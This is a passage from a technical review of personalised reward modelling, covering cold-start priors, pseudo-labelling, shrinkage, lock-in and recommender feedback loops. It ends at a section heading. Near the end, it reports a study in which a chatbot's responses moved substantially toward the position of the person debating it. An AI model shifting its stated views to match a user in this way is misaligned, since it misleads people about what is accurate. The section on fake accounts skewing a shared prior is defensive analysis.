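P-GenRM, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, developed at Alibaba, has no numerical weights for Ana. A language model reads her past choices, writes a description of her preferences and a weighted list of criteria for the current question, and then scores the candidate answers against that list. To borrow from other people, the system groups such descriptions into fifty clusters, each with a typical profile called a prototype. It assigns Ana to the nearest prototype and finds the users most similar to her. The score of an answer is

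average of m scorings from Ana's own history + average of n scorings from similar users' histories

The similar users act as the prior, but their average always gets the same weight as Ana's, whether she has made three choices or three hundred. The shrinkage formula would give hers more weight as her feedback grew.

| Scorings used | Accuracy, Chatbot Arena | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from the person | 72.7% | 65.3% |
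| 16 from the person | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 from the person | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 from the person, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 from the person, 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding eight similar users helped about as much as adding sixteen more scorings from the person's own history, and took half the computation. Adding sixteen similar users removed the benefit, presumably because the later ones were less similar. The standard errors are about 1.6 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.7 on PRISM, so the differences between the best settings could be due to chance.

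Most of these methods estimate a single set of weights for each person, so their predictions don't reflect whether the weights were estimated from five choices or five hundred. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead uses a probability distribution over the weights, so predictions can be less confident when the weights are uncertain. For example, if Ana's estimated score difference for a pair is 2, the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 0.88. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 2, averaging over the plausible values lowers the probability to about 0.78.

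On simulated users with very diverse tastes, this method predicted 95.1% of new users' choices, compared with 90.5% for a shared model. PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for the users it was trained on, but only 81.1% for new users. A factorised reward can evidently still overfit if its basis rewards or weights fit the training users too closely.

### Learning from responses that nobody has rated

All these methods pool comparisons from different people. PerSPL, from Xu and colleagues, also uses responses that nobody has compared, which take almost no effort to generate. It predicts which of these responses each person would like, then trains on those predictions, called pseudo-labels. Its reward has the same form as LoRe's, with two to five basis rewards and weights that sum to one.

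Comparisons alone do not support such guesses. They determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so all of a prompt's scores can shift by an arbitrary amount. A single unrated response has no second response to be compared with, so the system has to compare its score with a threshold that applies to all prompts. In the earlier example, with scores of 101 and 100 for one prompt and 1 and 0 for another, any threshold between 1 and 100 would accept both answers to the first prompt and reject both answers to the second.

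PerSPL removes the offset by adding a penalty on the squared average of the two scores in each pair:

0.01 × ((r⁺ + r⁻) / 2)²

r⁺ is the score of the chosen answer and r⁻ is the score of the rejected one. Shifting each pair in the example to 0.5 and −0.5 makes the penalty zero without changing the difference within either pair, and a threshold of 0 then separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Xu and colleagues prove that the expected loss from comparing a chosen and a rejected answer across prompts exceeds the ordinary loss by at most a quarter of the variance of the pair averages, so reducing that variance makes scores comparable.

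Centring assumes that every pair of answers has the same average quality, even when one pair is excellent and another is dreadful. A high score therefore means that an answer is better than the alternatives people usually see for that prompt, not necessarily that it is good.

The next step converts scores into pseudo-labels for each person separately. PerSPL lists the scores of all the answers in Ana's comparisons and marks each as chosen or rejected. It then fits the chance of being chosen as a function of the score, with the sole requirement that the chance never falls as the score rises. Suppose her first four comparisons give these scores:

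| Score | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's choice | rejected | rejected | chosen | rejected | rejected | chosen | chosen | chosen |
| Fitted chance | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three scores in the middle are out of order, so the method pools them and gives each the average, one third. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, an unrated response that scores 0.6 becomes a positive example for Ana, one that scores −1 becomes a negative example, and one that scores 0 gets no label. Another person's weights and fitted chances will differ, so a positive example for Ana can be a negative one for someone else.

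PerSPL then trains a new reward model from scratch on the real comparisons and the pseudo-labels, with 60 to 80% of the weight on the real comparisons. It uses the new model to replace all the pseudo-labels and repeats the cycle. For new users, it keeps the basis rewards fixed and adapts only the weights on them.

Xu and colleagues compared PerSPL with seven other methods on four datasets. In HelpSteer2, people rated responses on five qualities, and each simulated user gives those qualities different weights. The table shows the accuracy for new users.

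| Dataset | Comparisons per newcomer | Shared model | LoRe | Meta Reward Modeling | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated users | 9 | 89.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2, simulated users | 10 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 71.2% |
| Reddit TLDR, real labellers | 50 | 64.3% | 68.4% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, real visitors | 12 | 78.1% | 78.4% | 77.2% | 81.0% |

PerSPL had the highest average on every dataset, but its margins on real people are small. On Chatbot Arena it beat the shared model by 2.9 percentage points, or about eight of the roughly 285 test choices that newcomers made in each run. The five runs reshuffled the same 38 people, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the method would do with others. On HelpSteer2, the shared model is a weak baseline because it scored four points lower than the existing reward model it was trained on top of,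 which supplied the activations and scored 67.4% without further training.

Pseudo-labels account for only part of the lead over the other methods. On HelpSteer2 and Reddit TLDR, adding them to a centred model raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points for existing users and by 0.0 to 0.6 points for new users. Xu and colleagues didn't run this test on Chatbot Arena, where the lead was largest.

Self-labelling can also reinforce early mistakes. Suppose the shorter answers in Ana's comparisons also happened to be the correct ones, and the first model learns to reward brevity. It will label short, wrong responses as ones she would like, and the next model will be trained on those labels as if they were further evidence that she wants brevity. A model can learn from pseudo-labels what responses look like, but they contain no new information about Ana. PerSPL limits the damage in several ways, including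 giving real comparisons more weight and starting fresh in each round, but none of these can correct an error that is consistent with everything she has chosen so far.

Bad pseudo-labels did harm in the experiments. Without centring, adding pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for existing users by 2.9 to 6.5 points. The confidence threshold may offer little protection, because PerSPL fits each person's probabilities to the same comparisons that trained the reward model. If the model separates all of Ana's chosen answers from the rejected ones, nearly every fitted probability is 0 or 1 and almost nothing counts as uncertain. On HelpSteer2, lowering the threshold to 0.5, which in effect labels everything, reduced accuracy by only 0.19 points.

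Xu and colleagues also tested PerSPL on feedback in which they had deliberately reversed some of the choices. PerSPL led Meta Reward Modeling by 5.1 points when they reversed 40% of the choices and by 6.7 points when they reversed half. Reversing half the choices at random removes all information about people's tastes, so the 6.7-point lead can't come from learning those tastes, and the 5.1-point lead may not either.

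Pseudo-labels also helped more when the unrated responses came from the same language models as the comparisons. In a test with simulated users and a fifth of the choices reversed, they added 3.2 points with the same models but only 0.7 points with different ones. A service that replaces its language model would therefore lose much of the benefit until its users had compared some of the new model's answers.

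## Where does a new person's prior come from, and whom does it misjudge?

Before Ana makes her first choice, a system can predict it only from assumptions about her. The choices of earlier users are usually the best basis for those assumptions, but a newly launched service has no earlier users. It could instead use facts about Ana such as her age, ask her a few questions, or draw on what a language model has learned about people in general.

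### A prior from a language model

Arcanjo and colleagues compared several of these sources on seven datasets of consumer choices. Their method, Agentic-Priors, prompts a language model to estimate how much a person would pay for each feature of a product, then converts the amounts into a prior over the person's weights. It uses amounts because weights have no natural units, so a language model has no basis for guessing them directly.

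In one dataset, Swiss travellers choose between a train, a car and Swissmetro, a proposed underground maglev line. The prompt describes a traveller, such as a woman aged 39 to 54 commuting without luggage. The model estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour, and how much more she would pay for one means of transport than another if both took equally long and cost the same. Suppose its first estimate is 30 francs an hour, or 0.5 francs a minute. If each extra franc lowers her reward by 1, each extra minute lowers it by 0.5. The method then rescales the weights by how much each feature varies in the survey. If travel times have a standard deviation of 80 minutes and costs one of 50 francs, the weight on time is −0.5 × 80/50 = −0.8, and the weight on cost is −1. The prior is a bell curve around these values, and Bayes' rule updates it as she makes choices.

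Every weight gets the same standard deviation of 1, because the language model's estimates of its own uncertainty were poor. When Arcanjo and colleagues prompted it for a plausible range for each amount, the ranges were so narrow that the traveller's choices hardly changed the estimated weights. They had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the estimates adapted as fast as they did with the fixed standard deviation, and the widened prior's first predictions were less accurate (54.7% against 62.5%). Prompting the model eight times and using the spread of the answers also gave too narrow a prior.

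The table shows how often each prior predicted the choices of 100 test users per dataset before seeing any of their choices.

| Dataset | Prior centred on zero | Language model, task only | Language model, personal facts | Other users' choices | Other users' choices, personal facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| Everyday trips in London | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 71.1% | 78.3% |
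| New cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| New cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car, US | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Beer, US | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards, US | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.1% | 74.5% |

When the language model was given personal facts, its prior beat the zero-centred prior on all seven datasets, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on the Swiss and London data, partly reflect a weak baseline, since the zero-centred prior did worse than guessing there. Compared with guessing, the gains are about 28 and 37 points. The zero-centred prior did badly because randomly drawn weights tend to give an option with extreme features either a very high or a very low probability. Averaged over many draws, such options get the highest probability, but travellers seldom choose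 them.

Arcanjo and colleagues measured the value of the language model's knowledge by fitting hierarchical models to random samples of users and estimating how many users these models needed to outperform the language model's prior. They compared accuracy and log-loss, which averages −log of the probability that a model gave to each actual choice and so penalises confident mistakes. By log-loss, the language model's prior was worth between about 6 and 40 surveyed users, depending on the dataset. By accuracy, it was worth at most about 6, except for beer, where the estimate was 65 (95% interval 19 to 432). The log-loss estimate of about 6 users, for Chinese car buyers, overstates the prior's value. Its log-loss there was 1.150, worse than the zero-centred prior's 1.100, and it beat the priors fitted to the smallest samples only because those priors were overconfident.

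The advantage also fades as a user makes choices. On three datasets, the zero-centred prior caught up in accuracy after a single choice, and on three others it still trailed by 2 to 4 points at the end. When the same language model predicted choices directly, with the person's earlier choices in its prompt, it was up to 18 points less accurate than updating a prior and never significantly better.

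Most of the other language models that Arcanjo and colleagues tried had similar accuracy. Gemma 3 12B was the exception, because the amounts of money in its answers were implausibly large. Its log-loss on the Swiss data was 1.95, far worse than the 1.09 of the zero-centred prior.

### What do personal facts add?

Personal facts made the language model's prior more accurate on three datasets and less accurate on four, but only one of the four declines, a 3.2-point drop on credit cards, was statistically significant. Personal facts also did little for the prior learned from other users, improving its accuracy by more than two points only on London trips and beer.

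Some of the facts in the London and beer datasets come close to describing past behaviour. The London data records whether a traveller has a driving licence, a car in the household or a free travel pass, and the beer data records what kind of beer a shopper usually buys and how often. The credit-card data has only age, gender and income. An assistant would therefore probably learn more from the length of the emails Ana writes than from her date of birth.

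### Which question should the system ask first?

Ana can also tell the system what she likes, but she won't answer many questions before she gets any help. The few she is asked should therefore be the ones likely to reveal the most about her other preferences.

Suppose earlier users fall into two equally common types. Step-by-step instructions appeal to 90% of the first type and 10% of the second, while jokes appeal to half of each. Ana is equally likely to answer yes or no to a question about either. But either answer about instructions would raise the probability of one type to 0.9, reducing the uncertainty about her type from 1 bit (an even chance between two possibilities) to 0.47. Her answer about jokes would leave it at 1 bit, so the system should ask about instructions. If 80% of the first type and 20% of the second also like worked examples, a yes to the question about instructions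 would raise the chance that Ana likes worked examples from 0.5 to 0.74.

This expected fall in uncertainty is called information gain. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, use it to choose questions in a method called CAPE. PReF also picks the most informative comparison, but its prior treats a person's weights as unrelated. CAPE first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. In tests, after one simulated user strongly rejected a conversational tone, CAPE next asked about formal definitions. It asked a user who wanted that tone about humour instead.

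The test of CAPE covered medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with 50 simulated users per problem. Each user cared about only two to four of the criteria for a good answer. CAPE asked each user five questions, predicted their whole profile and passed it to GPT-4.1, which wrote the answer. GPT-4.1 also scored how well the answer suited the user, on a scale where 0% is a generic answer and 100% is one written with full knowledge of the profile.

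CAPE averaged 80.8% across the four subjects, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. But assuming that each user had average preferences, without asking any questions, scored about 75.5%, so five questions added only about five points.

Choosing the questions well accounts for little of that gain. Five well-chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between assuming average preferences and knowing the person's preferences fully, and five random ones closed 21%. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned links between preferences, the answers stayed close to the population average however many questions the system asked. The paper also cites an earlier evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to find out what users wanted led to answers that suited those users less than generic ones. CAPE's results may overstate how well it would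 work for real people, who are less consistent than simulated users with fixed profiles.

### People far from the average

Shrinkage can make the estimate for an unusual person much less accurate. In the earlier rating example, the prior and the person's own data get equal weight after nine ratings. For someone three standard deviations from the mean, the shrunken estimate then has an expected squared error of 2.5, compared with 1 for an estimate from that person's ratings alone.

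In general, if opinions vary across people with variance t² and each of n ratings has noise variance s², shrinkage hurts anyone whose distance d from the mean satisfies

d² > 2t² + s²/n

The right-hand side falls as a person gives more ratings, so the prior hurts a growing share of people, though by less and less.

| Ratings given | Error from the person's ratings alone | Error with the prior, three standard deviations from the mean | Share of people the prior hurts |
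|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 7.38 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 8% |
| 36 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 13% |
| 144 | 0.063 | 0.087 | 15% |

After one rating, the prior improves the estimate for almost everyone, including this unusual person, because a single rating is so noisy. Compared with using the person's ratings alone, the prior does the most harm after about a dozen ratings, when those ratings would already give a fair estimate but the prior still gets almost half the weight.

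A simple remedy is to give the prior less weight than would minimize the average error. If the system treats the prior as worth three ratings instead of nine, the average error after nine ratings rises from 0.50 to 0.63, but the error for the person three standard deviations from the mean falls from 2.5 to 1.1. The share of people the prior hurts drops from 8% to under 1%.

This weakens the prior for everyone, though only unusual people need protection. Efron and Morris use a more selective remedy, a cap on how far shrinkage can move an estimate. The cap always applies to someone very far from the mean, so their estimate is their own average moved toward the mean by the full cap, m. If that average has a noise variance of 1, the expected error is 1 + m², which *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) gives as the maximum for anyone. A cap of 0.5 limits the expected error to 1.25,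 while a cap of 1 limits it to 2 but keeps more of the benefit of shrinkage for typical people.

A heavy-tailed prior such as the Cauchy has a similar effect without a fixed limit, because its pull on the estimate weakens when a person's data are far from the mean. The table compares the estimates when a person's average has a noise variance of 1, the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the Cauchy prior has a scale of 1.

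| Distance of the person's average from the population mean | Bell curve | Bell curve, movement capped at 1 | Cauchy, most probable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

The drawback of a heavy-tailed prior is that it also accepts extreme averages that come from careless ratings. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs that the data override a heavy-tailed prior when the two conflict, but caution that the proofs don't cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

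People who look unusual may also belong to a minority with tastes of its own. *Avoiding prior data conflict in regression models via mixture priors* proposes combining several distributions in one prior for cases where a single prior and the data conflict. Suppose 90% of people's opinions centre on 0 and 10% centre on 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If Ana's nine ratings average 4, a single bell curve with the same overall mean and variance estimates her opinion at 3.0. A mixture of two bell curves gives a probability of 0.86 that she belongs to the minority and an estimate of 3.7. But a mixture can protect members of a minority only once they have given enough feedback to stand out. After one rating of 4, the probability that Ana belongs to the minority is 0.20, and the mixture's estimate of 1.1 is no better than the single curve's 1.2.

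Park and colleagues analyse a method that sorts people into clusters and fits one reward model to each. Using more clusters reduces the error from treating different people alike, but increases the error in estimating each cluster's rewards.

### When is a prior worse than none?

Unlike the priors discussed so far, a language model's prior can be wrong about people in general, not just about some of them. Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Jump Start or False Start?*. They had language models simulate people's answers to surveys about vaccines, immigration and holiday destinations, trained a bandit algorithm on up to 10,000 simulated choices, then let it learn from the answers of real respondents. They compared its regret, here the number of times it failed to pick the option the respondent chose, with that of an algorithm that started without the simulated data.

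In the vaccine survey, starting from GPT-4o's simulated choices reduced regret by 11.5%. Bayley and colleagues then reversed a growing share of those choices.

| Simulated choices reversed | Change in regret, 1,000 simulated choices | Change in regret, 10,000 simulated choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −7.8% | −11.5% |
| 30% | −4.2% | −7.5% |
| 40% | −2.2% | −3.0% |
| 50% | +3.9% | +7.8% |
| 70% | +7.9% | +32.4% |

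Reversing half the choices at random leaves no information in them. The algorithm still treats them as real observations, so it starts with a strong prior that people have no preferences, and real answers change it only slowly. This is why 10,000 bad examples did more damage than 1,000.

Bayley and colleagues also replaced some choices with random ones. This never made the algorithm clearly worse than starting from nothing, and they conclude that random errors are less harmful than reversals. But with two options, a random replacement matches the original choice half the time, so replacing 70% of choices, the most they tried, reverses only about 35%. That is below the level at which reversals did harm.

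Some priors increased regret even without deliberately added errors, though by much less than the corrupted priors did. Simulated choices from the model Qwen 3 increased regret in the travel survey by 1.4% to 2.5%. In the immigration survey, training the algorithm on 10,000 simulated choices from Llama 3.1 increased regret by 1.4%, but that estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

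To explain the failures, Bayley and colleagues define a prior error as the distance between the prior's weights and the true ones, weighted by the prior's confidence. For a single weight, it is roughly the mistake multiplied by the square root of the number of simulated observations behind the prior. If the true weight is 1 and the prior puts it at 0.8, the error is 0.4 with four observations and 2 with a hundred. Starting from zero with the confidence of one observation gives an error of 1. Their theory guarantees a better regret bound only when the prior's error is below that of starting from zero, so a nearly correct prior can miss the guarantee if it is too confident.

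In all three surveys, the language models with smaller prior errors reduced regret more. But calculating the error requires the true weights, which Bayley and colleagues estimated from the real respondents' answers. A new service has no such answers, so it can't calculate the error before launch. An error measured for one version of a model may also not hold for another, because an older version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave better priors than the version available in autumn 2025.

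A service could instead monitor the language model's mistakes as it goes. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, had GPT-4o-mini predict which news articles a reader would click, and treated its guesses about articles the reader wasn't shown as extra data. The weight on each guess was

0.3 × exp(−10E)

where E is a running average of the model's squared errors on articles the reader was shown. An average error of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.11, and an error of 0.3 cuts it to 0.015. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. In a single run of 100 rounds, this version had a regret of 33, compared with 32 without a language model and 26 with a constant weight of 0.1. The wording of the prompt mattered more. With the same constant weight, a generic prompt about rewards raised regret to 35.

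### Who can distort a shared prior?

A prior learned from other people also passes on any false feedback they give. Park and colleagues show how one labeller can gain by exaggerating when a single model serves everyone. In their example, each labeller divides a probability of 1 between two answers. One labeller's honest report is 0.6 and 0.4, and all the others report 0.2 and 0.8. The system takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1, so 0.2 and 0.4 become 1/3 and 2/3. If the first labeller instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the lowest values are 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to the 0.6 and 0.4 that this labeller wanted, however many others disagree.

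The rule in this example is unusually easy to manipulate. If the system averaged the reports of a hundred labellers, the same lie would move the result by less than 0.003.

Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge each labeller for the harm their report does to the others. Suppose three labellers' true probabilities for the first answer are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the system averages their reports, and each labeller's loss is the squared distance between that average and their true probability. If all three report honestly, the average is 0.33. The third labeller loses 0.071 and pays a charge of 0.036, the total loss their report causes the other two, for a total of 0.107. Reporting 1.0 instead would move the average to 0.47 and cut the third labeller's own loss to 0.018, but it would raise the charge to 0.142, for a total of 0.160. Park and colleagues prove that, with such charges, reporting honestly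 is each labeller's best choice whatever the others report.

They suggest that a regulator could collect the charges as a tax, or that a company could deduct them from labellers' pay. Neither option suits an assistant whose users give feedback for free. But users have less reason to lie when each has a personal reward model, because a false report makes their own model worse. The greater danger is a user who doesn't care about their own results and wants to influence what newcomers see.

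Such a person could open many accounts. Suppose a service has 1,000 real users whose opinions have a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker adds 50 accounts that all report an opinion 5 above the mean. The estimated population mean rises by 0.24, but the estimated variance more than doubles, so the system gives the prior less weight and newcomers' own feedback overrides it sooner. If the attacker instead adds 200 accounts that report an opinion only 1.5 above the mean, the estimated mean rises by 0.25 and the variance by less than a third. This attack requires more accounts, but it is harder to notice and affects newcomers for longer.

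Weighting users equally, as LoRe does, makes the problem worse, because a fake account with a few comparisons has as much influence as a real user with many. Attackers may also tamper with stored data directly. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies attacks on the data a bandit algorithm starts from.

If an attacker has distorted only the population mean, a newcomer's own feedback gradually corrects the estimate. It can't correct the shared basis rewards in LoRe or in Park and colleagues' method, because both methods keep them fixed. If false feedback has made a basis reward score padding as thoroughness, Ana can lower her weight on it, but this also lowers the weight on any real thoroughness it measures.

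## Why does the estimate drift once the system chooses what the person sees?

Suppose a system estimates in January that Ana picks the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, and in June it estimates 80%. She may have come to prefer shorter answers for a reason unrelated to the system, such as a busier job. Or her taste may be unchanged, and the system may have learned that she likes short answers and started writing them well and pairing them with poor long ones. Or months of short answers may have made her less patient with long ones. Her recorded choices could look the same in all three cases.

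Extra data can help separate these explanations. If the system picks some pairs at random in both months, what it has learned about Ana doesn't affect which answers she compares in those pairs, so a higher rate of short choices among them in the second month suggests that she has changed. To find out whether the assistant caused the change, the service also needs data from similar users whose assistant didn't adapt to them. Comparing them with users whose assistant did adapt gives an average effect across many users, which may differ from the effect on Ana.

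Sinha and colleagues try to remove a recommender's influence without such data, using a single snapshot of everyone's ratings. They say this is impossible without strong assumptions, because any rating could equally well reflect a true preference or the recommender's influence. Their model assumes, among other things, that the recommender's influence never dominates. It also holds people's true ratings fixed, so it can't represent a recommender that changes what people want.

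### Lock-in

If only the estimate moves, as in the second explanation, the damage can last. Suppose Ana would like 70% of answers in style B and 60% in style A. The system starts with a uniform prior for each style, which treats every rate of likes from 0 to 1 as equally probable. After k likes in n answers in a style, its estimate for that style is (k + 1) / (n + 2). It shows her one answer in style B. She happens to dislike that answer, so B's estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

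A system that always shows the style with the highest estimate now switches to A. It returns to B only if A's estimate drops below 1/3, which requires her dislikes of A to exceed twice her likes by at least two. Let q be the chance that dislikes minus twice the likes ever rises by one from its current value. A dislike, with probability 0.4, achieves this at once. A like lowers the count by two, so it must then rise three times. Hence

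q = 0.4 + 0.6q³

which gives q = 0.457. The chance of ever rising by two is q², or 0.21. With a probability of 79%, the system never shows her style B again. Since she dislikes the first B answer 30% of the time, about 24% of people with her tastes would lose their preferred style after a single answer.

The later data don't reveal the mistake. A's estimate settles near its true value of 60%, so the system predicts her reactions well, while B's estimate is still based on one answer. If the system had overrated B, it would have kept showing B and corrected the estimate. Its lasting errors are therefore mostly underestimates of things it has stopped showing.

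In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when a greedy system, one that always takes the option that currently looks best, can get stuck like this. It can happen when the system's assumptions allow a decoy, which is a false account of the rewards in which the wrong option looks best but has its correct reward. Here the decoy is "A pleases Ana 60% of the time and B 33%". Showing only A can never refute it, because it is right about A. If a decoy is possible, unlucky early data can trap the system permanently, and the loss then grows in proportion to time. Slivkins and colleagues prove only that the chance of this is above zero, and note that it may be very small. If the assumptions rule out decoys, the greedy system eventually learns. For example, a system that knew the two rates add up to 130% could work out B's rate from A's.

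A prior learned from other people changes which people get stuck with an option they like less. Suppose the prior is that B pleases 70% of people and A pleases 60%, and it has the weight of ten answers. After one dislike, B's estimate is 7/11, or 0.64, still above A's, so the system keeps showing B. But if B pleases only 40% of people, the system starts with A, and someone who would love B may never see it.

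The direct remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing an option that doesn't currently look best. Suppose the system picks one of the two styles at random for one answer in ten. If Ana gets 200 answers a month, about ten of them will be in style B because of this random choice. If her like rate were ten percentage points lower for B than for A, she would like about one fewer answer a month. Thompson sampling explores more where its estimates are uncertain. After six likes in ten answers for A and the single dislike for B, it would choose B 19% of the time. After 60 likes in 100 answers for A, it would still choose B 16% of the time, because there is no new feedback on B.

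### Interest that grows with exposure

Ana's tastes stayed fixed in that example. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a person whose interests respond to what the system shows. Each item, which may be a single video or a whole category, has an interest level μ that can be any positive or negative number. Each round of their simulation works as follows:

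1. The system shows the five items with the highest scores in its internal model.
2. The person clicks on each of them with probability σ(μ).
3. A click raises the interest in that item by a small step δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ.
4. The system updates its model from the clicks.

With δ = 0.01 and an interest of 1, the person clicks 73% of the time, so the expected change in interest is (0.73 − 0.27) × 0.01, or about 0.005. At an interest of 3, it is 0.009. Interest above zero tends to climb, and faster as it rises, while interest below zero tends to sink. The simulation draws a different δ for each item. About half are negative, and clicking on those items makes the person tire of them.

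Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if their distance from where they started,

√ Σ (μ now − μ at the start)²

eventually exceeds every limit. In weak degeneracy, the interests may come back between extremes, whereas in strong degeneracy they move away for good. Weak degeneracy needs very little. It is enough, roughly, that the system keeps showing an item and that there is always some chance of interest rising further when it is high and falling further when it is low.

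An accurate model can speed up this degeneration. A system that knows the person's interests exactly shows the five items they like most, and the resulting clicks strengthen those interests, so it shows the same five again. A less accurate system spreads its choices over more items, so interest in each one grows more slowly. In the simulation, degeneration was fastest with a system that picked the items with the largest δ, which also earned the most clicks in the long run. The perfectly informed system came next, followed by two learning algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, which gives a bonus to items it is uncertain about. Random recommendations were slowest because, with five places and 100 items, they show each item only a twentieth of the time.

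Exploration therefore slows the loop without stopping it, though a small amount can speed it up. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the perfectly informed system's scores, interests degenerated faster because the system found items that reinforced themselves more strongly than its original five. Degeneration slowed only as they increased the noise further.

Adding new items can stop degeneration altogether, because a person's interest in an item can't drift without limit if the system shows that item only a limited number of times. If the pool of items grows more slowly than the number of places to fill, the system must eventually show some items without limit. In the simulation, random recommendations and UCB stopped degeneration even when the pool grew slowly, because they spread their choices widely. Thompson sampling needed the pool to grow in proportion to time, and the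 perfectly informed system degenerated at every growth rate tested.

An assistant writes a new answer every time, so its pool of answers grows automatically. But if Ana likes a style more as she sees more of it, new answers in that style won't keep the estimate from drifting.

All this depends on exposure increasing interest, an effect people may resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who adjust how often they click to limit changes in their opinions. In its numerical experiments, users who clicked at a fixed rate drifted most. Those who clicked less and less returned to their original opinions, but in the long run they got no benefit from the service.

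### Retraining on the system's own choices

Repeated retraining can cause harm even if nobody's preferences change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 people with fixed tastes who each chose one item per step. Each choice depended on the person's own impression of the item and on its place in the recommendations. The system either trained once, halfway through the 100 steps, or retrained at each of the last 90 steps on everything people had chosen so far.

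To see whether people's behaviour became more alike, they paired similar users and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. They compared this overlap with what perfect recommendations would produce. After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above that level and then returned to it. With constant retraining, the overlap kept growing for every method except random recommendations, without a matching gain in how much people valued their items. People who got the least value tended to have the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour.

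The loop also distorts testing. Chaney and colleagues point out that held-out data from a running system favour models that resemble that system. A new reward model may look good on Ana's past choices partly because it makes the same errors as the model that selected the answers she saw. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data raised the value people got and reduced the excess overlap.

### How strong are these loops in practice?

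A field experiment on a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users suggests that a recommender can miss a person's interest because it lacks feedback, and that very little new feedback may be enough to reveal it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyse a campaign of clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended once a person had received one clip. In the study's sample of 200,000 people, 18.5% of the treated group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

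The treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more time overall during the campaign, and its usage stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities, and so rarely showed them any, until their reactions to the clips corrected its estimate. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, because the platform randomised the boost but did not randomise the recommender's response to it. The campaign was meant to get people to sleep, so the correction may not have helped anyone.

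Exploration can also be worthwhile at scale. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, reserved places for new and little-watched videos on a platform with billions of users. They split both the videos and the users between the two arms of the experiment, so that discoveries in one arm couldn't affect the other. Over three months, the arm with exploration had about 50% more videos that reached each of several thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million positive reactions. Ordinary tests often make exploration look useless or harmful because they measure the immediate loss of engagement but miss such gains. On a video platform, much of the gain goes to other viewers, but with a personal reward model, the person who sees the experimental answers also benefits from what the system learns.

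Other evidence suggests that the loops are weaker than simulations imply. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. They also cite three studies of online news that found evidence against filter bubbles, although another study found that the films MovieLens recommended became less diverse over time. According to *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), even large experiments reach opposite conclusions. Live experiments tend to be short, while simulations can run for any length of time but depend on their assumptions. The conclusion can also depend on what researchers measure. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes how recommendations can lead each person to explore more while total demand concentrates on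 fewer items.

There is less evidence on assistants. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people read statements about a controversial topic or debated it with a chatbot. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's responses moved substantially towards the position of the person it was debating. Giving the chatbot information about the person made both shifts larger. This suggests that a personalised assistant may change what it tells people more readily than it changes their opinions. But each person had only one conversation, and firm opinions on controversial topics are harder to shift than a mild preference for short answers.

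### Can diverse users replace exploration?

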